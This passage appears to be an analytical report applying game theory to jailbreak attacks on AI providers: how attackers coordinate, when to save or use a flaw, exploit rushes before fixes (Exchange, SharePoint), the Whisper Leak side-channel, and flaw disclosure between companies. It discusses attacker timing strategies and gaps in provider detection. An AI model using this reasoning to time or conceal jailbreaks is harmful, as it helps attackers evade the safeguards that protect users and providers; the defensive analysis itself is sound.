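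A message from another attacker is hard to weigh because it is evidence about both the provider's capacity and what that attacker is likely to do. Suppose there are two attackers, and each message adds an error typically as large as the one already in the signal it reports. An attacker who weighs the evidence correctly when estimating capacity will count his own signal twice as heavily as the other's message.

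| Own signal | Message received | Own estimate of θ | Estimate he expects the other to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In both rows, the attacker believes θ is 0.70. But in the second row he expects the other attacker to think the provider is weaker, and so to be more likely to attack. This gives him more reason to attack than in the first row, so a rule based only on his own estimate can't be right in both.

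Mahdavifar and colleagues also show that a more complicated rule, which takes the messages into account separately, gives an equilibrium if the signals and messages are noisy enough. They suspect that no such symmetric equilibrium exists for every level of noise, but haven't proved it. Their result means that the formula θ* = 1 − c may not apply to attackers who talk to each other, though such attackers may still be able to coordinate.

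Attackers may also lie to each other. Morris and Shin discuss two players who can talk about their signals before choosing whether to attack. If neither gains from the other's attack unless he attacks too, they can tell the truth and reach the best result for both. If each gains from the other's attack whether or not he attacks himself, both have a reason to exaggerate the chance of success, and neither will be fully honest. For example, someone who sells access to jailbroken accounts profits when other people attack, so they have good reason to doubt him when he says the provider is overwhelmed.

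### A defence that attackers can't see

So far the provider's capacity has been fixed, but a provider may be able to call in extra reviewers without telling anyone. Lukyanov and Yosifov study a defender who has this option and receives a private signal of θ. Extra help is worth paying for only when it could change the result, which it can't do if the defender is too weak to win even with help or strong enough to win without it. The defender therefore calls in help only when its signal falls in a middle range.

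This can bring back several equilibria even when private signals are much more precise than public information. If attackers are cautious, their attacks are small, and extra reviewers can defeat them under a wider range of conditions. The defender then calls in extra reviewers more often, which justifies the attackers' caution. If attackers are bolder, extra reviewers change the outcome less often, so the defender calls them in less often, which justifies the boldness.

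Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that, for one set of numbers, there are exactly three equilibria in which all attackers use the same cutoff. In this example, an attacker has to be about 92% sure of success before he attacks. The extra help can absorb 80% of all potential attackers, and using it reduces the defender's payoff by 71% of the value of survival.

| Equilibrium | Without extra help, attacks succeed if θ is below | Defender's behaviour |
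|---|---|---|
| Most cautious attackers | 0.004 | Calls for help over a wide range of signals |
| Bolder attackers | 0.044 | Calls for help over a narrow range of signals |
| Boldest attackers | 0.081 | Never calls for help |

The condition τ < √(2πβ) holds easily in this example because public information is very vague (τ = 0.001), but more than one outcome is still possible. The condition therefore guarantees a single outcome only when there is no hidden defence of this kind. If the defender lost more than about 93% of the value of survival by using extra help, it would never use it, and there would again be a single cutoff.

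Lukyanov and Yosifov chose the numbers to prove that the effect is possible, and they make no claim about how often it occurs. All three thresholds are below 0.1, so the equilibria differ only for providers with very little capacity of their own. They cite an earlier model by Jann and Schottmüller, in which a defender invests secretly and there is only one equilibrium if there are enough potential attackers. These results don't show that secret defences are dangerous, but a provider can't assume that they will always discourage attacks.

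### What attackers learn from a failed attack

In the game that Angeletos and colleagues study, attackers can also try again in every period until they succeed, and they receive new private signals as time passes. They can't see how many people attacked before, but they know whether the provider is still in control.

The first period is the same as in the game with a single attack. If the provider survives, everyone learns that θ is above the first threshold. This rules out a provider too weak to withstand a lone attacker, so nobody would attack again unless they expected others to attack too. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which attackers never try again. If they receive no new information after the first attack, this is the only equilibrium.

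New private information can make another attack possible. Suppose a provider's reputation is so good that the public estimate of θ is 2, twice the capacity needed to withstand an attack by everyone at once. The estimate and the private signals both have a standard deviation of 1, and c is 0.2. The first attack succeeds only if θ is below about 0.31, so a provider with a true capacity of 0.6 survives it. As attackers collect more private signals, they rely less on the provider's reputation, and eventually an attack becomes possible that would succeed against any capacity up to nearly 0.8. The provider could lose to that attack even though its defences have not changed.

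Such an attack is possible but not certain, because staying out also remains an equilibrium. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that a defender's strength may determine whether the defender eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. Quiet periods, in which no attack can happen, alternate with periods in which one could happen at any time. Public news or a small drop in the defender's capacity can trigger the change from one to the other.

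A large attack that fails discourages later attacks more than a small failed one does, because surviving it is better evidence that the target is strong. Attacks at different times are therefore substitutes in this game, even though attacks in the same period are complements. After surviving a large wave of misuse, a provider may have a long quiet spell and could mistake it for a loss of interest, when attackers may only be waiting for better information.

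For this to work with jailbreaks, people have to know that an attack took place and failed. They would know if the provider suspended hundreds of forum members in a week, but might not if they only noticed that a few strangers had stopped posting.

### Laboratory tests with people and algorithms

Economists have tested parts of the theory by having volunteers play the attack game. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) summarises several of these experiments before comparing people with trading algorithms. The evidence that people use thresholds is fairly good. In a 2020 study by Szkup and Trevino, people attacked on one side of a threshold and stayed out on the other, but their thresholds differed from the predicted ones and didn't change as predicted when signals were more accurate.

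The effect of public information is less clear. In theory, giving everyone the same information can allow two very different outcomes, with no way to predict which will occur. When Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this in 2004, people still settled on a single threshold, and they attacked somewhat more readily than with private information. Mahdavifar and colleagues quote a laboratory study as finding only small differences in behaviour between public and private information. Public news may therefore encourage attackers without making the outcome unpredictable.

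In a 2023 experiment by Kim and Palfrey, participants all knew how much a successful attack would pay, so attacking together and not attacking were both equilibria. They coordinated on attacking only 12% of the time. Yang compares this with a predicted 50%, but two equilibria need not be equally likely. The result does suggest that groups of strangers often fail to take an opportunity that would benefit all of them.

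People may also stop reasoning after a few steps. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, cite one laboratory study that found only limited support for the theory and another in which models of limited reasoning often explained behaviour better. In the example above, someone who stops after two rounds knows to attack if his signal is below 0.26 and to stay out if it is above 1.02. In between, he has to rely on something else, such as optimism or a rumour.

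Yang had simple learning algorithms play the same kind of game. Each algorithm used past results to estimate the payoffs of attacking and staying out for each signal. It usually chose the option with the higher estimate, but sometimes chose at random to keep learning. He ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each version of the game. The algorithms could settle on attacking even when they had no information about an attack's payoff, whereas people in a similar position rarely did.

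With inaccurate private signals, the algorithms attacked more readily than people but less readily than the theory predicts. With accurate signals, they sometimes attacked so readily that they lost money on average. Like people, they responded more strongly to public signals than to private ones. Public information made them attack less often overall, but it also made the threshold they settled on vary more between sessions. They sometimes coordinated on signals that Yang had deliberately made irrelevant.

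Yang attributes these departures from theory to the way the algorithms learn. Each one averages its past results, but those results depended on how the others behaved while still learning, so the averages can be a poor guide to the reward from attacking later. The algorithms were also much simpler than today's AI agents. They could not read a post or reason about what another player believes, so these results are weak evidence about how agents built on language models would behave.

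### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Few researchers have fitted a global game to real events. Baker and colleagues did so for coups, treating each country in each year as a separate game. They distinguish between how much people would gain by overthrowing a government and how feasible it would be. Coup attempts have become less common, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Baker and colleagues want to know whether governments have become stronger or people have less to gain. They also mention a small literature on bank runs, debt runs and currency attacks.

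No study appears to have fitted a global game to data on jailbreaks, and doing so would be hard. Historians record coup attempts and their results, but usually only the provider can see how many people are using a jailbreak, and no outsider knows how many more its staff could handle. Researchers would also need to measure what attackers believed at the time. The formula θ* = 1 − c can therefore help researchers reason about attackers, but nobody can yet use it to predict how many attackers a provider must be able to handle.

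A sudden rush of attackers doesn't by itself show that they encouraged one another. In the Hugging Face incident, a stable minority of the AI agents attacked for about thirty hours before the rush. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% eventually took part. Graber attributes the rush to public discoveries, although it resembles a bank run. In his basic model, each additional attacker makes waiting more attractive to the rest.

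To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to separate the effect of news about the flaw from the effect of news about how many people are exploiting it. Suppose members of one forum learn of an improved jailbreak, while members of another learn only that thousands of people are already using the old one. If attacks jump only among the first group, people are probably responding to the jailbreak itself, and hiring more reviewers to prevent overload would do little to stop the rush. If attacks jump among the second group, the attackers may be counting on safety in numbers, although some may have taken the size of the crowd as evidence that the jailbreak works.

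## When an attacker saves a flaw and when he uses it

An attacker who has found a flaw and told nobody has to decide when to use it. If he uses it today, the provider may notice and fix it, and he won't have it next month, when he might need it more. If he waits, somebody else may find and report it, or the provider may remove it by accident in a routine update. The best time depends on how likely he is to lose the flaw in each case and how much he would gain by using it today.

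### One attacker with one flaw

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using a flaw now and saving it, with governments' stocks of software exploits in mind. In each period, which might be a year, the attacker learns the stake, s, which is what he would gain by using the flaw now. He knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next high one will come. Stealth, S, is the chance that the flaw will still work next period if he uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if he doesn't. The discount factor, w, reduces the value of later gains. If w is 0.9, a dollar gained next period is worth 90 cents now.

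The attacker picks a threshold, T, and uses the flaw whenever the stake is at least that high. If V is the value of holding a working flaw, then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (E[s | s ≥ T] + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

The first part covers the periods in which he uses the flaw. He gains the average of the stakes that reach the threshold, and with probability S he still has a working flaw next period. The second part covers the periods in which he waits. V is on both sides because an attacker whose flaw survives is back where he started. Solving for V gives

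V = Pr(s ≥ T) × E[s | s ≥ T] / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Suppose a fair die roll sets the stake each period. An attacker with a threshold of 5 uses the flaw a third of the time and gains 5.5 on average when he does. The table shows the value of each threshold for two different flaws, with w = 0.9.

| Lowest roll on which he uses the flaw | V if P = 0.8 and S = 0.5 | V if P = 0.99 and S = 0.2 |
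|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 4.27 |
| 2 | **6.60** | 4.75 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 6.02 | **5.38** |
| 5 | 4.95 | 5.30 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 4.40 |

The holder of the first flaw should use it on any roll except a 1. The holder of the second should wait for at least a 4, because that flaw will almost certainly remain usable if he saves it but probably won't if he uses it.

A quicker way to reach the same result is to compare the value of the attacker's future if he waits, wPV, with its value if he uses the flaw, wSV. Using the flaw loses him w(P − S)V, so he should use it when the stake is at least that much. The loss is 1.78 for the first flaw and 3.83 for the second, so the lowest rolls at which he should use them are 2 and 4. If use makes discovery no more likely, P equals S and the loss is zero, so he should use the flaw at every opportunity. Someone who jailbreaks a model on his own computer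 is roughly in this position.

The software flaws in the evidence that Axelrod and Iliev cite are closer to the second flaw. Attacks using previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, which would mean an S of about 0.31 over a year if attacks ended at a constant rate. They also cite a rediscovery rate of 3–5% over three years for flaws in two browsers, which puts P close to 1, though later counts found more rediscovery.

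The distribution of stakes matters as much as S and P do. If the stake is the same every period, waiting only delays the reward and risks losing the flaw, so the attacker should use it at once and for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who live off stolen credit card details. But in international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces of a die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder of the first flaw should wait for at least a 4, and the holder of the second should wait for a 6. The second will wait five periods on average before using his flaw. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their exposure by what they see when little is at stake.

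Attackers gain less by waiting when more people are searching for flaws. With S fixed at 0.2, the best threshold in the original die game falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1 as P falls from 0.99 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for exploits to have this effect. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents now let many parties find the same software flaw independently and cheaply. If so, attackers have less reason to save software flaws for a crisis and more reason to use them on ordinary targets now. But a second discovery leads to a fix only if the finder reports the flaw or uses it carelessly, so P may stay high if everyone else who finds the flaw also keeps it quiet.

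Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with several real events. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had low persistence because it relied on four previously unknown flaws, and fixing them could have disabled it at any time. It also had high stealth, as its designers took great care to hide it and it escaped detection for 17 months. Both properties favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. Axelrod and Iliev contrast this with a case of economic pressure in 2010, when China cut off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other supplies. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

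These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened. They suggest that China's army used its tools for everyday espionage because it expected either low persistence or high stealth. Since they can choose either explanation after the fact, the model can explain almost any early attack.

### Rivals who learn of the flaw one after another

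So far, other people have affected the attacker only by changing P. But if several attackers know about the same flaw, each may try to use it before the others make it useless, and none of them knows how many learned of it before him.

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) studies this problem in a stock market. Traders discover one after another that shares are overpriced. The price is still rising, so each gains by holding his shares, but it will crash once enough traders have sold. A trader who has just discovered the overpricing can't tell whether he is among the first or last to know. He waits at first because a crash is unlikely to come immediately and would cost him little. Over time, a crash becomes more likely and would cost him more, so he eventually sells. In equilibrium, each trader sells a fixed time after his own discovery, and the bubble can continue long after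 all of them know about it.

With a flaw, an attack corresponds to a sale and the fix to the crash. An attacker gains by waiting if the attack becomes more valuable with time, for example because he is still getting into better targets. Once several of the attackers who know about the flaw have used it, the provider notices and repairs it, and the rest can no longer use it.

The analogy isn't exact, because a trader caught in the crash still has shares worth something, while an attacker whose flaw stops working may have nothing. If latecomers always lose everything, there is generally no equilibrium in which everyone waits for a while. Depending on the numbers, attackers either strike as soon as they learn of the flaw or wait until something else ends it. A moderate delay makes more sense for attackers who can fall back on an older method.

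Brunnermeier and Morgan (2006), in *Clock Games*, adapted the theory to small groups and tested it on 192 people. Each player in a group of six held an asset whose price rose by 2% every half-second. At some point its true value stopped growing, and each player learned this after a random delay. The first three to sell received the current price, and the others only the true value.

The theory predicted that players would wait 23 periods after their own message before selling if the messages were spread over 90 half-second periods, but only 5 if they were spread over 50. Players who get their messages close together can guess more accurately when the others will sell, so each has more reason to sell just before them.

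Players also wait less when there are more of them. With twelve players instead of six, and still only three places, Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula gives a wait of about 4 periods instead of 23. The third of twelve messages usually arrives sooner than the third of six, so waiting is riskier. If a dozen groups know of a flaw, each should therefore use it sooner after learning of it than if only six knew. This assumes they know roughly how many others have it. An attacker who wrongly believes he is the only one will wait too long.

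In the experiment, the third player to sell waited 12.3 periods on average in the first version and 6.7 in the second. These averages leave out players who were still waiting when the game ended, and correcting for them gives about 17 and 11. Players waited less when the messages came closer together, but the difference was smaller than predicted. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, a later replication, also found shorter waits than predicted, although they moved towards the prediction as players repeated the game. Attackers rarely practise on the same kind of flaw dozens of times, so they may strike earlier than the theory suggests.

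In another version, players could see one another's sales. The theory predicts that everyone will sell as soon as one player does. The average gap between the first and second sales fell from 23 periods to 4. An attacker who sees someone else use his secret flaw has a similar reason to hurry, because a fix will probably follow.

### Why an expected fix can cause a rush

News of a coming fix can change even a lone attacker's decision. Suppose the holder of the second flaw in the table, who was waiting for at least a 4, learns that the provider will release a fix before the next period. P and S both drop to zero. He now loses nothing by using the flaw, so he uses it whatever the roll.

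The effect is larger if the stakes double with each roll, because the attacker was then waiting for a 6. If 60 attackers hold the same flaw and each faces different stakes, about 10 of them will use it in an ordinary period. When they learn of the coming fix, all 60 will use it. They can do this without knowing about one another, even though it looks like a coordinated attack.

Attackers who know about one another have a further reason to hurry. Abreu and Brunnermeier found that a date everyone has long foreseen changes nothing by itself, because traders have already allowed for it. Unexpected news can make them all sell at once, even if it contains no information about the shares' value, as long as each expects the others to react. News of a fix is a stronger trigger, because attackers also learn from it that the flaw will soon be worthless.

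Attackers would have even less reason to wait if they all knew exactly when the flaw would be fixed. If only the first few attacks can succeed, nobody wants to wait until the last day, because others could attack the day before. Nobody then wants to wait until the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. The traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model can't reason this way because they don't know when the bubble began, so they can't work out when it must end.

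### Microsoft Exchange and SharePoint

The best-documented rush of this kind involved Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. The dates below come from a timeline by the security journalist Krebs (2021) and from *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), the security company ESET's account of the attacks it detected.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Earliest known attacks |
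| 5 January | A researcher reports the main flaws to Microsoft |
| 18 February | Microsoft confirms 9 March as the target date for a fix |
| 26–27 February | Targeted attacks turn into worldwide scanning for vulnerable servers |
| 28 February to 2 March | At least four more hacking groups use the flaws |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the fix a week early |
| 3 March | Attackers have broken into tens of thousands of servers |

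The four additional groups attacked before the fix came out, so they can't have worked out the flaws by studying it. ESET did not know how they had obtained the exploit.

One suspected source of a leak was the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft tells about 80 security companies about flaws early so that their products can block attacks. Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft had sent some of these partners sample attack code on 23 February. Investigators thought some tools in the second wave of attacks, which began around 28 February, resembled that code. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft feared a tip-off around 18 February. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft told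 reporters that it had seen no sign of a leak from inside the company and that it would penalise any partner responsible for a leak. These reports describe an ongoing investigation and don't establish that anyone leaked the code.

The attackers may have rushed because they expected a fix. *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Nick Weaver, who noted that the attacker had been fairly subtle in January and inferred that in late February the attacker either knew or guessed that the exploits would soon be worthless. The model predicts such a rush when persistence collapses, because the attacker then has no reason to stay hidden.

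However, the number of groups with the exploit also rose in late February, and more groups would have carried out more attacks even if none of them expected a fix. A count of all attacks therefore can't show whether attackers sped up because they expected one. A leak from the programme could have given the new groups the exploit and the news of the fix at the same time. Evidence that the original attackers changed their behaviour before anyone else joined in would support the explanation that they were reacting to the coming fix.

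The rush continued after the fix came out, and ESET saw many more groups attacking from 3 March. For one large set of attacks, ESET couldn't tell whether the attackers already had the exploit or had derived it from the fix. According to Krebs, 82,000 servers still lacked the fix on 12 March.

Attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, surged in a similar way in 2025. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that hackers launched a global campaign one day before Microsoft planned to distribute a fix. The victims included hospitals and the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Dustin Childs, who works on software flaws at the security company Trend Micro, said that Microsoft had notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint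 Flaw* reported that he thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used this information to build the exploits. Microsoft was investigating the possibility. The attackers may have rushed to act before the fix, or they may have happened to finish their exploit that week.

Both cases are well known because the surges were so large. To estimate how often an expected fix triggers a surge, researchers would also have to count the fixes that Microsoft shared with its partners and then released without one.

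### Saving a jailbreak

Someone who uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot swear gets about the same enjoyment from it every day, so he should use it at once and keep using it until it stops working. Someone who wants help with a single grave act, such as an attack on a hospital's network, gains nothing from the jailbreak until his plan is ready. Every earlier use risks alerting the provider, so he should keep the jailbreak secret and unused until then.

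A jailbreak for a hosted model probably won't stay usable for as long as a software flaw. The provider may break it without knowing it exists, by releasing a new version of the model, or hobbyists may discover the same trick and use it until the provider blocks it. If an unused jailbreak has a 98% chance of surviving each day, the chance that it lasts 100 days is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An attacker would need to save 17 jailbreaks to be 90% sure that at least one still works on day 100. This assumes that their chances of survival are independent, but a single new version of the model could stop them all.

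He also can't check that a saved jailbreak still works without sending it to the provider. If jailbreaks are easy to find, he would do better to look for a new one once his plan is ready. Saving them makes most sense when they are hard to find but likely to keep working, and even a universal jailbreak that took months to develop might not last.

Hobbyists shorten the time that jailbreaks keep working. This gives a serious attacker a reason to act sooner if his plan is nearly ready. If it isn't, he may be left without a working jailbreak.

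A rush before a fix should be easier to prevent on a hosted model than on Exchange, because the provider can change the model without announcing it first. But providers sometimes announce a new model before it replaces an old one. People who have saved jailbreaks for the old model would then know they had little time left to use them, and might all do so in the model's last few days.

These conclusions about AI come from the models, and there is only indirect evidence that people save jailbreaks. The Discord users who kept the "Anarchy" prompts to themselves were presumably already using them, and Gasmi and colleagues only inferred that people keep severe jailbreaks private.

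A provider's logs could contain more direct evidence, such as a jailbreak that someone tried once, left alone for weeks and then used for a serious request. Even a careful search would undercount saved jailbreaks, because one that stopped working before its owner ever used it would leave no trace.

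## How defenders learn of a flaw and tell one another

An attacker who saves a flaw for later leaves nothing in the provider's logs, so the provider has to find the flaw in its own tests or hear about it from someone else. Even then, other companies whose models have the same flaw may not know about it.

### Six ways to find out

| Route | What the provider sees | How early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
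| Its own tests | Flaws its testers think to look for | Before release, at best | Flaws that appear only in real use |
| Monitoring of use | Requests and answers on its own computers | After attackers start using the flaw | Attacks on downloaded models, and eavesdropping |
| Bug bounties | Reports that fit the bounty's rules | Once a finder has written up the flaw | Flaws outside the rules |
| Outside researchers | Often a full explanation with examples | Sometimes months before publication | Flaws whose finders give up or go public |
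| Forum monitoring | Jailbreaks that people post | After at least some attackers have them | Closed groups |
| Other providers | Flaws in similar models | After another company learns of them | Whatever that company keeps to itself |

Providers test their models by having people or software attack them, a practice called red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that these tests concentrate on the model and neglect the software and people around it. A tester who attacks only the model could miss a prompt injection that does damage because a recruiter's software lets the model send emails. They also cite research that found most testing is in English only. In their view, testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, so providers need to keep looking afterwards.

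Tests can at least catch techniques that are already public. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It ran 1,500 attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

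Both companies could easily have afforded to run such a search themselves. They may have done so and decided not to block what they found, so the results don't prove that they were unaware of the jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are useful.

Monitoring works best against flaws that many people use heavily. Forum monitoring also depends on where the provider looks. A provider that watched only the sites that collect jailbreaks would have learned of "Anarchy" months after Discord users did.

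### What companies agree to hear about

Bounties and outside reports are useful only if companies accept them. Piao and colleagues searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors on the vendors' websites, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They took the vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company, covering nine kinds of product, from language models to data-science software.

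| What the vendor offers | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| A bounty that pays for reports | 40% |
| A disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| Nothing the researchers could find | 36% |

Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Prompt injection appeared in 14 policies, 10 of which accepted reports of it, and jailbreaking appeared in 11, three of which accepted it. The acceptance rates given earlier, 71% and 27%, come from these small groups and do not describe all AI vendors. Some companies accept reports of AI flaws without mentioning them in their policies, such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool and has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

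Companies gave several reasons for declining jailbreak reports. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when a user gets the model to talk like a foul-mouthed pirate, but not when a user uses the model's answer to attack a hospital. OpenAI said that a model's safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. It was one of eight vendors that sent people who found AI flaws to another channel, such as a web form, where they could expect no reward.

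According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write that no other leading developer offers a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

A company that accepts a report may still do nothing about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen, but complain that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI and knows people at many of these companies, so someone who finds a flaw and lacks such contacts can probably expect a weaker response.

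Reporting is also difficult because many application makers build on someone else's model. If a customer reports a jailbreak to the maker of a homework app, the maker may be unable to fix it, and the customer may not know whose model the app uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's provider or say which models they use. Model providers were much better prepared for reports than the other companies. Only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms.

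These figures describe policies up to August 2025. Companies were revising their policies quickly, and at least 20 vendors changed what they said about AI in 2024 alone.

### Reporting the same flaw many times

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models creates extra work for its finder. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems to find out how much. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, bounty platforms and universities. Some of the security researchers among them tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

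Eight of the 12 systems involved some coordination with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Whoever finds a flaw therefore has to contact each company.

The forms are fairly short. Someone reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might have to fill in as few as 17 fields in total. Finding the right forms and working out what each company accepts is harder than filling them in, and many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed. After submitting the forms, the finder may have to answer questions from several companies and argue with each about whether the flaw is serious.

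When a finder has many companies to tell about a flaw, even a small chance of giving up on each report makes it much less likely that all of them will be told. If a flaw affects five providers and the finder has an 80% chance of completing each report, the chance that all five hear about it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The forms also fail to collect some of what the companies need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model has the flaw and how the finder reached the model, for example through the website or through another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The people who handle reports also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the 12 forms ask. Without this information, a company may leave a report in the queue until the details are online and attackers have read them.

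The new form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read and that the finder can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The system doesn't keep copies by default, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system also can't warn a company if the finder doesn't realise its model is affected.

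0DIN, a bounty programme owned by Firefox maker Mozilla, gives finders a reason to check whether a jailbreak works on more than one vendor's models. It accepts reports about any company's model and scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors whose models are affected. If five vendors are tested, a jailbreak that works on all five vendors' models scores two points more on this measure than one that works on a single vendor's.

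### The Whisper Leak case

The Whisper Leak flaw is a rare case in which researchers recorded companies' responses to the same warning. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time over an encrypted connection. An internet provider, or someone on the same café network, can't read the words but can see the size and timing of the pieces. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that these patterns often reveal whether a conversation is about a particular topic. For 17 of the 28 models tested, the method could pick out some of the target conversations with almost no false alarms.

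Providers had to find this flaw in their own tests or hear about it from a researcher. They could hardly have discovered the attack by monitoring use, because the eavesdropper never sends them anything.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | McDonald and Bar Or begin to notify providers |
| August | OpenAI and xAI introduce fixes |
| September | Mistral introduces a fix |
| October | Microsoft introduces a fix for the models it hosts |
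| November | McDonald and Bar Or publish |

Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or work at Microsoft, whose security team helped them contact the other companies. A student who found the same flaw would probably have received even fewer replies.

In the paper, the researchers say they notified 28 providers, the same as the number of models they tested. Those models came from only 11 companies, so the researchers either warned many providers whose models they hadn't tested or counted models instead of companies. Without a reliable count of providers, we can't calculate what share fixed the flaw.

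The fixes came at different times, which created a further risk. Part of OpenAI's fix was visible in code that it publishes. An attacker who noticed the change could have worked out its purpose and tried the attack on Microsoft's service, which Microsoft fixed about two months later. Providers can reduce this risk by agreeing to release their fixes on the same date, but then the fastest company's users have to wait for the slowest company.

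Most of these companies could also have acted sooner. Other researchers had already published a related attack, and in March 2024 the internet company Cloudflare announced a defence against it in its own AI products. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar defence only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them more than a year later. Publishing a flaw doesn't ensure that every affected company will see it or realise its own product is vulnerable.

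Whisper Leak harms the provider's own customers, which gives the provider a stronger reason to act than a jailbreak does. Companies may respond less readily to a jailbreak that mainly endangers strangers.

### Why finders and companies keep quiet

People who look for flaws may break a company's terms of use, and sometimes the law. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of the others. But the promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak under one company's safe harbour may be taking a legal risk if she tries it on a rival's model to see whether that company needs a warning too.

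If a flaw makes an image generator produce sexual images of children, it may be illegal to keep or send the evidence, and no company can waive the criminal law. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this for only one of the 12 systems they examined.

Some bounty programs require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps the details from attackers while the company works on a fix, but it can also stop the finder from warning other companies with the same flaw. An exception for affected providers would solve most of this problem. Without one, a finder may have to turn down the bounty to be free to warn them.

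Companies that warn each other about flaws risk breaking competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other because they could use such exchanges to fix prices or divide up the market. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made an exception for information that helps to prevent or investigate a cybersecurity threat. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a similar exception for AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that the existing exception may not cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.

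Companies also have a commercial reason to stay silent. A company that tells a rival about a jailbreak helps protect the rival's users, but gains little unless the rival does the same. It may also have to admit that its own model had the flaw. If the companies expect to exchange reports of flaws for years, however, each has a reason to share so that the others keep sharing.

Every company that learns of a flaw can leak it, and Microsoft feared that one had leaked its Exchange flaws. If each company told has a 0.05% chance of leaking the flaw on any given day, the chance of a leak over a 90-day embargo is 4% with one company, 20% with five and 72% with 28.

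Telling another company can do more good than harm, even though it makes a leak more likely. With five companies already informed, telling a sixth raises the chance of a leak by about 3.5 percentage points. If a leak would cause 10,000 attacker-days across all the companies, telling the sixth adds 350 expected attacker-days. Telling it is worthwhile if its fix would prevent more than 350.

Sending the details of a flaw to a company that ignores them adds risk without preventing harm. The finder can't know in advance which companies will ignore her, but she can ask each one for a security contact and send the details only to those that reply.

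### Sharing between AI companies

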